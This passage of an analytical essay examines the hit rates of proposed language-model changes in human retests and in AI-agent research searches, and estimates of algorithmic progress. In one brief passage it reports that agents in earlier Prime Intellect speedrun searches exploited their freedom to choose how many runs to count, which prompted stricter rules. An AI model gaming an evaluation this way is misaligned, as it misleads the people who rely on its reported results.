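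The ranking at 1.2 billion weights did not predict the ranking at 3 billion. Softpick fell from first among the seven to sixth. The three changes that include QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, took the top three places at the larger size. In a random ordering, that would happen one time in 35. This pattern was spotted after the fact, so it deserves some suspicion, but it suggests that QK-Norm is a real improvement that the correction excluded.

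### Were these the published changes?

Several of the versions that Zhao and colleagues tested differ from the published ones, including their one success.

Attention gives each earlier token a score, *x*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax with a function that gives token *i* the weight

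max(e^*xᵢ* − 1, 0) / Σ|e^*xⱼ* − 1|

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/*n* from each, where *n* is the number of tokens, and set negative results to zero. Both versions ignore some tokens completely, but they choose them differently. The original ignores every token whose score is zero or less, while the retested version ignores every token with no more than the average weight.

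Zuhri and colleagues mainly wanted to stop models from giving large weights to irrelevant tokens, and they succeeded. Their function was about as accurate as softmax in a model with 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion it scored between 2.5 and 6 points lower on every benchmark. They kept the settings they had used for softmax, so retuning might narrow the gap. Still, the version that did well in the retest is arguably a new change, and the published one failed its inventors' larger test. On a strict count, none of the 19 published changes passed every stage.

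The failures have the same problem. Hyper-Connections keep several running totals in parallel, where residual connections keep one, and the network learns how to read from them, write to them and mix them. In the retest, Hyper-Connections lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion weights and broke down at 3 billion. But Zhao and colleagues had left out the learned reading and mixing, because their shared code gave no access to each layer's input. The original paper, *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found that freezing those parts raised the loss by 0.021, about two-thirds of the method's gain.

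With Attention Residuals, each layer takes a learned weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs instead of adding them all equally. In Zhao and colleagues' retest, this change lowered accuracy by 6 points. They write that they checked their version line by line against the Kimi Team's original. Yet their formula divides the score that determines each earlier layer's weight by about 45, the square root of the model's width, and the formula in the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) doesn't. The division probably makes the weights change much more slowly during training.

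The starting values also differed. The Kimi Team insist that the weights controlling the choice must start at zero, but Zhao and colleagues started them at small random values. This probably mattered less, because after the division by 45, the random values would change the initial mix of layers by only about 2%.

A third case looks like a plain mistake. The standard design multiplies attention scores by 0.125 before applying softmax. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of SSMax, another change to attention, that multiplies them by about 8.3 at the start of training. They say this closely matches the standard design because 1/8.3 is 0.12, but multiplying by 8.3 enlarges the scores instead of shrinking them. If the code follows the description, attention would have started far more concentrated on a few tokens than in the baseline. That might explain why SSMax lost 6 points at 1.2 billion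 weights and broke down at 3 billion.

Zhao and colleagues explain the results for Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals differently, saying that both help only in much larger models. They say the original gains from Hyper-Connections came from a model with 671 billion weights, but Zhu and colleagues reported gains in models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The Kimi Team found that Attention Residuals lowered the loss at all five sizes they compared, starting with a model that uses 194 million weights per token. In the same series, a version with less overhead matched a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

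Size therefore can't be the main reason for the two failures. Training length could be part of the reason, since Zhu and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in the retest. The differences between the versions seem at least as likely to have contributed.

Other researchers have had more success with both ideas. The Kimi Team tested a later version of Hyper-Connections, which constrains the mixing to keep training stable. The team had little reason to favor a rival to its own method, but found that it reduced the loss from 1.766 to 1.747. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that developers have adopted this version in frontier language models. *GHC* (2026) describes a simpler version that drops the mixing, keeps the learned reading and performs about as well. The paper names a Tencent language-model team among the adopters, so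 Tencent now uses a form of the method that its own researchers had recorded as a failure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using Attention Residuals in a model with 80 billion weights.

Adoption differs from a controlled comparison because developers can adopt a change that does little. Here, though, it is consistent with the experimental results. If both families of changes and the seven candidates that beat the baseline at 3 billion weights count as successes, the hit rate is 9 of 19, or 47%. This is the highest rate the evidence allows, and it is nine times the rate from the strictest test.

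At least one of the failures has independent support. DenseFormer, which adds up the outputs of earlier layers using fixed learned weights, made no clear difference in the retest. The Kimi Team also tried it and got a loss of 1.767, against 1.766 for their baseline. The two teams used different code and data, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Whether to retune

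Both retests trained nearly every change with one set of settings. This puts a new design at a disadvantage if it needs, for example, a lower learning rate.

Narang and colleagues answer that a useful change shouldn't depend much on such settings. They add that if the settings were to blame, at least a few changes would have suited them by luck, yet very few changes helped. The second point is weak, because a few changes did help, and lucky settings could be part of the reason.

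Narang and colleagues also tried retuning the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and has many settings to adjust. Its inventors had reported better results than the ordinary Transformer. With the standard settings, its loss after a short run was 2.40, against the baseline's 2.182. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on 2.40. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline.

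The two configurations that worked cut the number of repetitions from 16 to two and made the model slightly larger. This gives up much of the original idea, so it is arguably more than retuning. The case is good evidence about the Universal Transformer but weaker evidence about the other designs, since a change that starts 0.02 behind the baseline might need much less adjustment than one that starts 0.22 behind.

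Zhao and colleagues refuse on principle to retune the settings for each change. If they did, some changes would get more effort than others, and the comparison would partly measure that effort. This is a real danger, but a shared recipe can also favor some changes over others. They used the same peak learning rate at both model sizes, whereas the Kimi Team lowered theirs by about a third as their models grew from 194 million to 528 million active weights. HybridNorm broke down at 3 billion weights soon after the learning rate reached its peak, and Zhao and colleagues accept that other settings might have prevented this. Any company that wanted HybridNorm's benefit would try a lower learning rate before giving up on it.

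*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models from 100 million to 1.2 billion weights, tuning the settings for each. It found that the best settings for one optimizer can be poor for another, so using the same settings for both makes a comparison unfair. Inventors of new optimizers had reported that training ran 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. When both optimizers were well tuned, training ran only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights.

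A new optimizer needs retuning more than most changes do, because the learning rate applies to the optimizer's update rule. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned each optimizer's settings separately. A new activation function doesn't change the update rule, so it is more reasonable to expect it to work with the old settings.

Older audits show how much tuning can improve a baseline. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several. In a 2018 comparison, the original generative adversarial network, a method for producing images, did as well as newer versions once it had more compute to find good settings. The LSTM, a 1997 design, did best in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Recent systems for searching documents failed to beat a 2009 model on a standard test, and their inventors had compared them with weak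 baselines. Fuller tuning can therefore lower a hit rate as well as raise it.

The practical argument for a shared recipe is that it saves computing time. Each run at 1.2 billion weights took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on eight chips, so one run of each of the 19 changes takes about 13 days on that hardware. Trying 25 configurations of each would take more than ten months. *ArchSpace* (2026), a proposed standard for comparing designs, offers a compromise. Its three settings differ in how much a new design reuses the baseline's model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). Researchers compare the two designs at five compute budgets, then train models of 1 billion weights on about 160 billion tokens to see whether the gain lasts.

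The right rule depends on how the hit rate will be used. A developer who plans to spend months on a training run will retune anyway, and wants to know how a change performs at its best. Someone estimating how quickly an automated system could screen thousands of ideas may care more about how a change performs in a single run with default settings. Screening this way would find fewer improvements per attempt, but the system could make about 25 attempts with the compute needed for one tuned as thoroughly as the Universal Transformer.

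### A hand-picked sample

Zhao and colleagues chose their changes by hand, to cover the same categories as the earlier study. They say that the sample is neither complete nor random, and they limit their conclusion to the changes they tested.

Some of the changes chosen for the test had little chance of beating the baseline, which lowers the hit rate. Softmax-Cap limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, but scores almost never reached those limits at the short text length used, so the model was practically the same as the baseline. GeGLU is nearly a duplicate of SwiGLU, which is already part of the newer baseline. Narang and colleagues had earlier found a final loss of 1.792 for GeGLU and 1.789 for SwiGLU. Without these two changes, the rate after correction would be 2 of 17, or 12%, instead of 11%, so including a few weak candidates affects the rate much less than the choice of test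 does.

The results also depend on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues compared every change with a design that already included the earlier successful ones, and a change can look useless if it fixes a problem that one of those had already fixed. Someone who tested the same 19 changes on the 2017 Transformer might well find more improvements, though most would be of no use today.

The selection rules probably raise the hit rate. To enter the sample, a change needed a published evaluation on a model with at least 500 million weights, and either public code or a detailed description. The sample therefore includes only changes that their inventors thought worth an expensive test and worth publishing.

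## Searches that recorded every failure

An automated search starts at an earlier stage than either retest did, with the ideas an AI agent proposes. It logs every attempt, so anyone with the log can count the failures.

The best-known example is autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. Tan describes how it works in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. A person writes instructions in a text file. Following them, an AI agent edits the roughly 630 lines of code that define and train a small language model, then trains the model for exactly five minutes on one chip. The program measures the model's loss on text that it did not train on, in bits per byte, a unit that stays comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the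 previous code. It then repeats the process with a new edit, running about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

### About 20 successes in 700 attempts

According to AI Productivity, Karpathy left a private version running for about two days on nanochat, his own language-model project, which he thought was already well tuned. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. It searched on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model.

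He gives the result in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks the training time needed on eight H100 chips to beat the 2019 model GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. The agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The hit rate is therefore 20/700, or about 3%, if a success means a lower loss on the 12-layer model. Training became 2.02/1.80 ≈ 1.12 times as fast. Because gains multiply, it is easier to average their logarithms:

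Total gain: ln(2.02/1.80) ≈ 0.115

Mean gain per kept change: 0.115/20 ≈ 0.0058, or about 0.6%

Yield per attempt: 0.115/700 ≈ 0.00016, or about 0.016%

The yield per attempt divides the total gain by all attempts, including the failures. It comes to about 0.00024 doublings of speed per attempt.

The total gain looks solid. Karpathy measured it with new runs on a larger model, so the winner's curse should have little effect on it. Seven runs of the previous record setup scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677, and three of them missed the target of 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690, higher than the best of those seven, even though Karpathy had cut the training text per weight by 8%.

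It is harder to know whether all 20 changes contributed. VentureBeat reports that they were additive and "transferred perfectly" to larger models, but the *Leaderboard* gives only their combined effect. If six of the 20 did nothing, the mean gain of the other 14 would be about 0.8% instead of 0.6%. The yield per attempt would stay the same, so it is more reliable than the hit rate.

### Whether 276 attempts belong to the same run

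Tan describes another nanochat run, on eight H100 chips, in which the agent had kept 29 of 276 changes. Its hit rate of 10.5% is more than three times the two-day run's. VibeCodeHQ lists the two runs as separate results.

They could still be the same run at different times. When Karpathy released autoresearch on March 7, the eight-chip run was still going, and he said he would leave it running. He reported the two-day run on March 9. An agent making 700 attempts in two days would reach 276 after about 19 hours, which fits the dates. AI Productivity reports that the two-day run used a single chip, but 700 five-minute experiments would take 58 hours on one chip, somewhat longer than two days.

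The main difficulty is that 29 kept changes would have had to become about 20, perhaps because Karpathy merged some of them or dropped some that failed a later check. The 10.5% and the 3% would then be hit rates for one search under two tests of success. These accounts don't establish whether there was only one search, and adding the two sets of counts would be a mistake.

### Other searches

Tan reproduces a chart from the public autoresearch repository that shows 83 experiments and 15 "kept improvements". The first of the 15 is the unmodified baseline, so the agent kept 14 of 82 changes, or 17%. *AutoScientists* (2026), in which nine AI agents worked in teams on the autoresearch task, also counts the baseline as an accepted experiment. It reports that the agents accepted 8 of 75 experiments, or 10.7%. Without the baseline, the rate is 7 of 74, or 9.5%.

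*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search, in which the AI company Prime Intellect had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, work for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants in this version may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. The agents made about 10,000 runs and got down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect published the logs but no count of successes. The agents tried fewer than 10,000 different changes, because they ran many of them several times with different settings or random seeds.

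In one part of that project, the agents could test only ideas that passed a check for novelty. None of those ideas beat the baseline.

| Search | Attempts | Successes | Hit rate | Test of success | Gain on a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, two-day run | About 700 | About 20 | 3% | Lower loss, 12-layer model | 12% faster in total |
| Karpathy, eight-chip run | 276 | 29 | 10.5% | Lower loss | Unknown |
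| Karpathy, public repository | 82 | 14 | 17% | Lower loss after five minutes | Unknown |
| *AutoScientists* | 74 | 7 | 9.5% | Lower loss after five minutes | Unknown |
| Prime Intellect, all ideas | About 10,000 runs | Not counted | – | Target loss in fewer steps | Unknown |
| Prime Intellect, novel ideas only | Not counted | 0 | 0% | Fewer steps than the baseline | – |

The hit rates from 3% to 17% partly reflect how good the starting code was. In both the public repository's chart and *AutoScientists*, the first improvement was to halve the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which lets the model take about twice as many steps in five minutes. This change brought more than half of the total gain in *AutoScientists*, 0.009 out of 0.017 bits per byte. The original batch size was evidently a poor choice for such short runs. An agent whose starting code has an easy fix like this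 available will have a higher hit rate than one that starts with well-tuned code.

The same change would probably hurt in longer training. Karpathy found that doubling the batch size to about a million tokens helped a 26-layer model that trains for almost three hours. So the most valuable change found in a five-minute search can make a bigger model worse, and the public repository's 17% is not a reliable estimate of the rate of useful discoveries. The two-day run is more informative because its changes did help at 24 layers, though even that model is tiny compared with leading systems.

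### Lucky successes

In the simplest version of these searches, the agent keeps a change if a single run beats the best score so far. Some useless changes will pass this test by luck, and we can estimate how many.

Suppose that none of the changes has any effect and that the scores differ only through random noise. The baseline and the first attempt are then equally likely to be the better of the two, so the first attempt has a 1/2 chance of passing. The second attempt has a 1/3 chance of being the best of three, the third has a 1/4 chance, and so on. The expected number of lucky successes in *n* attempts is

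1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(*n* + 1)

If no change helps, an agent that keeps each change that beats its best score so far will still report about 4 discoveries in 82 attempts and 6 in 700, most of them early on. That is far fewer than the half of attempts that would pass against a fixed baseline, because each lucky score raises the score that later changes must beat.

These figures are only a rough guide to real searches. Many changes damage a model instead of doing nothing, which makes lucky successes rarer. But after a real improvement, the score to beat is a single new result rather than the best of many, so later changes can more easily beat it by luck. If the two effects roughly cancel, luck would account for about 4 of the 14 successes in the public repository's chart.

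adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one autoresearch session failed to replicate in the next, which is direct evidence that some of the successes were luck. Karpathy noted that one of these was a 5% warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training. The public repository's chart includes a change with that description among the kept improvements. Karpathy added that random seed 137 didn't help in the later session either. A seed only determines which random numbers the program uses, so any gain from changing it is luck.

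Reusing one validation set also creates a risk that the agent may select changes that suit that text. This is probably the smaller problem, because *AutoScientists* used about 21 million tokens of validation text, which is a lot to overfit with 75 experiments. The agent's changes to nanochat also raised scores on tests quite unlike the validation text.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, used a much stricter test on the same kind of speedrun. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times, using seeds it could not change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the nominal target of 3.28. The company estimates that this margin leaves about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. It added the rules partly because agents in earlier searches had exploited their freedom to choose how many runs to count. The baseline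 that the public contest had accepted at 3,250 steps needed 3,290 under the stricter test.

Even this margin gives less protection against false records as the number of submissions grows. If an agent submitted 100 different recipes, each with a true average of exactly 3.28, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one false record.

### Tuning or discovery

Most of the successes in the public repository's chart are adjustments to numbers already in the code. The agent raised two learning rates, lengthened the final period in which the learning rate falls, and changed a constant in the model's encoding of token order. It also shortened one attention window to a quarter of the full context and later to an eighth, which the chart shows as two improvements.

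If testing one change at 40 settings counts as a single attempt, those two improvements count as one success, and many of the failures would also merge. Whether the hit rate would rise or fall depends on how many settings the agent tried for each successful change and each failed one. The published summaries don't include those counts, but someone could work them out from the full logs.

Karpathy has said that the agent currently defaults to something like tuning unless it gets more specific instructions. Critics say conventional tuning software would have found most of the changes faster. They may be right about changes to batch size or learning rate, but that software cannot write new code, which the agent sometimes does. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent made two helpful changes to the model's design and did more tuning, and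 training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

In Prime Intellect's August experiment, 18 AI models made 153 separate searches, some lasting more than a week, and none found a fundamentally new method comparable to ReLU or the residual connection. They still made a lot of progress by combining and tuning familiar methods. The best result, from Claude Fable 5, was 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and a human record of 2,600.

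Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun or from the AI models themselves. A speedrun rewards small, quick gains, so an agent has little reason to spend days on an idea that will probably fail. The May experiment is somewhat stronger evidence that the models are the cause, because there the agents had to try new ideas and still made no progress. But that experiment used older models, which sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect was not convinced that the agents were right to abandon all the ideas they did.

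### Tricks the agent already knows

Because AI agents draw on human research, even a complete log of their attempts leaves out some of the work of finding an improvement. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives an example from a search based on autoresearch. In the 27th round, the agent replaced the model's normalization with RMS normalization, one of the few changes that had helped consistently in the retests at Google. The log records this as a success after 26 earlier rounds. It omits the human experiments that established RMS normalization and the rival methods that failed.

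Prime Intellect took away its agents' internet access in August, which removed only part of this help. The agents could no longer copy the latest speedrun entries, but they could still use older methods learned in training. The company says the winning ingredients all resembled methods in the literature.

In the May experiment the agents could read other contestants' entries, and Prime Intellect found that they needed new human records to keep improving. How much credit they deserve depends on the starting point. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, an archive of the logs, the standard method needed 3,500 steps and the best public record at the start was 3,225. Dividing the logarithm of each improvement by 10,000 runs gives three very different yields:

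| Starting point | Steps | Yield per run to reach 2,930 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3,500 | 0.0018% |
| Best public record at the start | 3,225 | 0.0010% |
| Human record at the end | 2,990 | 0.0002% |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because the agents would have found some of the same gains without help. The highest includes improvements that people had published before the search began. All three are far below the 0.016% from Karpathy's two-day run, but the comparison is rough because these yields count repeated runs of the same change and are measured in training steps instead of time.

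A search log also covers only the changes that the search allows. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent cannot edit the file that prepares the training data. But the last nanochat record set before the agent's improvements came mainly from a new dataset. Karpathy writes that he had tried many times to replace the dataset, with three named alternatives, and had failed each time. Another contributor then suggested the ClimbMix dataset, which helped immediately.

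The time to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 with that record. Its natural logarithm fell by 0.31, which is 2.7 times the total gain from the agent's 20 changes. Karpathy also changed the model's size and the length of training, so not all of the gain came from the data. But the change of dataset, a single human suggestion, probably contributed more than 700 automated attempts did, and no search that kept the dataset fixed could have found it.

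### Failures that later worked

Each of the 700 attempts builds on the changes the agent has already kept, so the 3% hit rate does not come from independent draws from a pool of ideas. The same change may help the original code but do nothing 200 attempts later, or the reverse.

Prime Intellect's August logs contain several examples of changes whose effect depended on the rest of the recipe. Claude Opus 5 retried an optimizer setting under a new recipe, and it produced a record. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had led to its previous record, because a new normalization method had made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps. In the May experiment, removing harmful additions improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, so some of the changes it had kept were no longer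 improvements by the end.

Other failures came from coding errors. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) treats crashes as part of a search's record, which makes sense for measuring computing time, since crashed runs use it too. But a crash may not show whether the idea is good. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful form of normalization because of errors in its own code, and weaker models generally took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Kimi K3 was more careful with an optimizer called SOAP. Its first version had a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the standard method. After the model found and fixed a bug, the loss fell to 3.57, which was still worse than the standard method but much closer to it.

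The hit rate also depends on which ideas the agent rejects before testing. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had agents propose several changes, compare them and run only the most promising. This produced better final results from the same number of training runs. A fair comparison with ordinary autoresearch would have to count the rejected proposals too.

### What developers say about larger models

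The companies that train the largest models do not publish comparable logs, so the evidence about their success rates is testimony. One example is the remark by OpenAI's Alex Paino about innovations that disappoint at large scale. He was describing ideas that had already passed a small-scale test, so even an exact figure from him would not be the success rate for all attempts.

Prime Intellect is similarly cautious about its own results, and says it has no strong conviction that speedrun methods would be useful in real model training. At least one has been useful there. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large models, adopted the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. However, people developed Muon, and as of April 2026 METR counted only four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents.

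The tests the largest companies have described are also small. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated AI research has agents improve a model on a CPU-only machine, and OpenAI's gives them a single H100 for less than a day. Neither test can show how often an agent's changes would still help in a full-size training run.

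## How large the gains are and how they change with scale

A hit rate gives a change that saves 1% of training compute the same weight as one that saves 99%. If a few successes account for most of the progress, the number of successes is a poor measure of how much a search has gained. To find out how much individual changes contributed to past progress, researchers need to estimate the total gain and measure the gains from individual changes.

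### An estimate of 22,000×

The best-known total comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information on about 231 of them to fit a formula. It predicts a model's loss from its number of weights *N*, its number of training tokens *D* and the time *t* since a reference date:

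loss = *A*/(*N*e^*at*)^α + *B*/(*D*e^*bt*)^β

The formula treats a newer model as if it had more weights and more data than it has. The rates *a* and *b* measure how fast that advantage grows. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so compute efficiency grows at the rate *a* + *b*.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×, or a little over 14 halvings. They call this extrapolation naive and never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data, though early researchers probably didn't train models large enough to show one. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies a total gain over nine years of between about 190× and 17 million×.

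Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises another problem with the formula, which assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some labs are ahead, and they may use less data because their better algorithms let them compete with less. Models trained on little data will then do better than expected, so the formula will underestimate β, which measures how much data helps, and attribute gains from growing datasets to the passage of time. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress in data efficiency is inversely proportional to β, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the rate could be nine times too high.

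The bias could also make estimates too low, because the labs with the best algorithms may have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5.

A ninefold error in an annual rate has a drastic effect because the rate compounds. If the error applied to the whole estimate, correcting it would reduce 22,000× to its ninth root, about 3×. Controlled experiments have found larger gains than that even in tiny models, so the full correction is probably too strong. Still, someone who worked on the original estimate calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter.

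### Measuring the parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the total gain from experiments. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The figures here come from the latest version of the paper, which revises several figures that other writers quote.

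| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of token order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| RMS normalization before each layer | RMS normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| RMS normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

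None of these gains reaches 2×, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes since 2017 predicts 3.55×, but a Transformer with all of those changes was only 1.33× as efficient as one with none. Multiplication also overestimates the gain from replacing an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, with a modern Transformer. It predicts 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×.

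Taking one modern component out of a modern design can exaggerate that component's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The retests at Google and Tencent added changes to a baseline instead, which avoids this bias but not the overlap.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. The figures of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, they got 2.7× and 5.9×. On a log scale, the combined gain from the changes since 2017 was therefore between a fifth and four-fifths of the predicted gain.

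Even after adding estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of only 75.8×. The total gain they were trying to explain is about 290 times larger.

### Two changes whose gains grow

Their explanation is that some improvements are scale-dependent. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers without the later changes, at sizes up to 29 million weights. They then fitted a curve to each design, after subtracting 1.9 from the loss for the part of text that no model can predict. With *C* for training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, the curves are:

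LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

Retro Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × *C*^−0.089

Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

The Transformers' loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the first two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a retro Transformer trained with *C* operations:

*C*(LSTM)/*C* = constant × *C*^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × *C*^0.33

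Every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. In the experiments, the modern Transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM at reaching one loss and 29× as efficient at reaching a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. This is the corrected mistake on Aschenbrenner's list of breakthroughs. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives these gains from the correction:

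| Training compute (operations) | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²¹ | 1.9× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |

For 2023, they assume a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations and reconstruct a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The shares below are measured in logarithms.

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
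| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts (from other studies) | 2× | 9% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | About 1.3× | 3% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only 7.2×, about 20% of their total gain on a log scale. Their formula represented the Transformer with a single constant factor, so the advantage it gained as models grew was presumably counted as part of the general trend over time.

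Gundlach and colleagues report a remaining gap of 6.5× between their total of 3,360×, which starts in 2012, and Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000×, which starts in 2014. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Over the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues cover, that rate would give about 93,000×, a gap of 28×. The confidence interval for the rate is so wide that neither gap is good evidence of missing improvements.

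The extrapolation is a bigger concern. At 40 training tokens per weight, the largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ operations. The reconstruction extends the Transformer's curve to 1.3 × 10²² operations. To get a gain of about 1,300×, it must also extend the LSTM's curve to about 1.7 × 10²⁵, eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total from 3,360× to 485× or 35,860×.

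The LSTM's settings may also have been suboptimal. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on scaling LSTMs. But the Transformer's advantage grows within the range they tested, so the evidence for scale-dependence is stronger than the evidence for the 3,360× figure. In their sensitivity tests, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

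### Progress without new ideas

When an algorithm's advantage changes with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Suppose that design B is 10 times as efficient as design A at this year's training budget, and that its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If a lab kept training B unchanged, with ten times more compute each year, its measured efficiency would double annually relative to A but stay constant relative to B.

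| Year | Compute | B's gain over A | B's gain over last year's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10× | – |
| 2 | 10 | 20× | 1× |
| 3 | 100 | 40× | 1× |
| 4 | 1,000 | 80× | 1× |

Nobody discovered anything after the first year. Yet someone who compares each model with A will correctly report that algorithms improve by 100% a year, while someone who compares each model with B will correctly report no improvement.

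Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers whose training compute grows 4.1-fold each year, the historical rate for notable models. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at 2× relative to Transformers without experts.

So a steep historical trend need not come from a steady supply of new tricks, although Aschenbrenner assumes it does when he extrapolates from the last decade to the next. But scale-dependence can't explain all the gains. Epoch AI notes in its essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely reason.

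### Mixture of experts

The 2× estimate for mixture of experts is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier studies and treated it as constant. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to measure how the gain varies. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for designs with and without experts, and found that the gain grows with compute as a power law. For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, their fitted formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by roughly a quarter.

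The formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² operations. To check this, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights on each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion weights. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute, but it needs almost three times as much memory to store its weights.

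Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also cites another study's estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ operations. The two estimates are far apart, but in both the gain grows with compute. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues from theory that adding experts sometimes changes mainly the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, in which case the gain should stay roughly constant as compute grows. Tian and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence, at least for the designs they tested.

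If 7× replaced 2× in the reconstruction and didn't overlap with the other gains, the total would rise to about 11,800×, and scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of the log gain. The example of zero growth would also need correcting, because with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain over Transformers without experts would rise by about 15% a year without any new idea.

### Recipes and data

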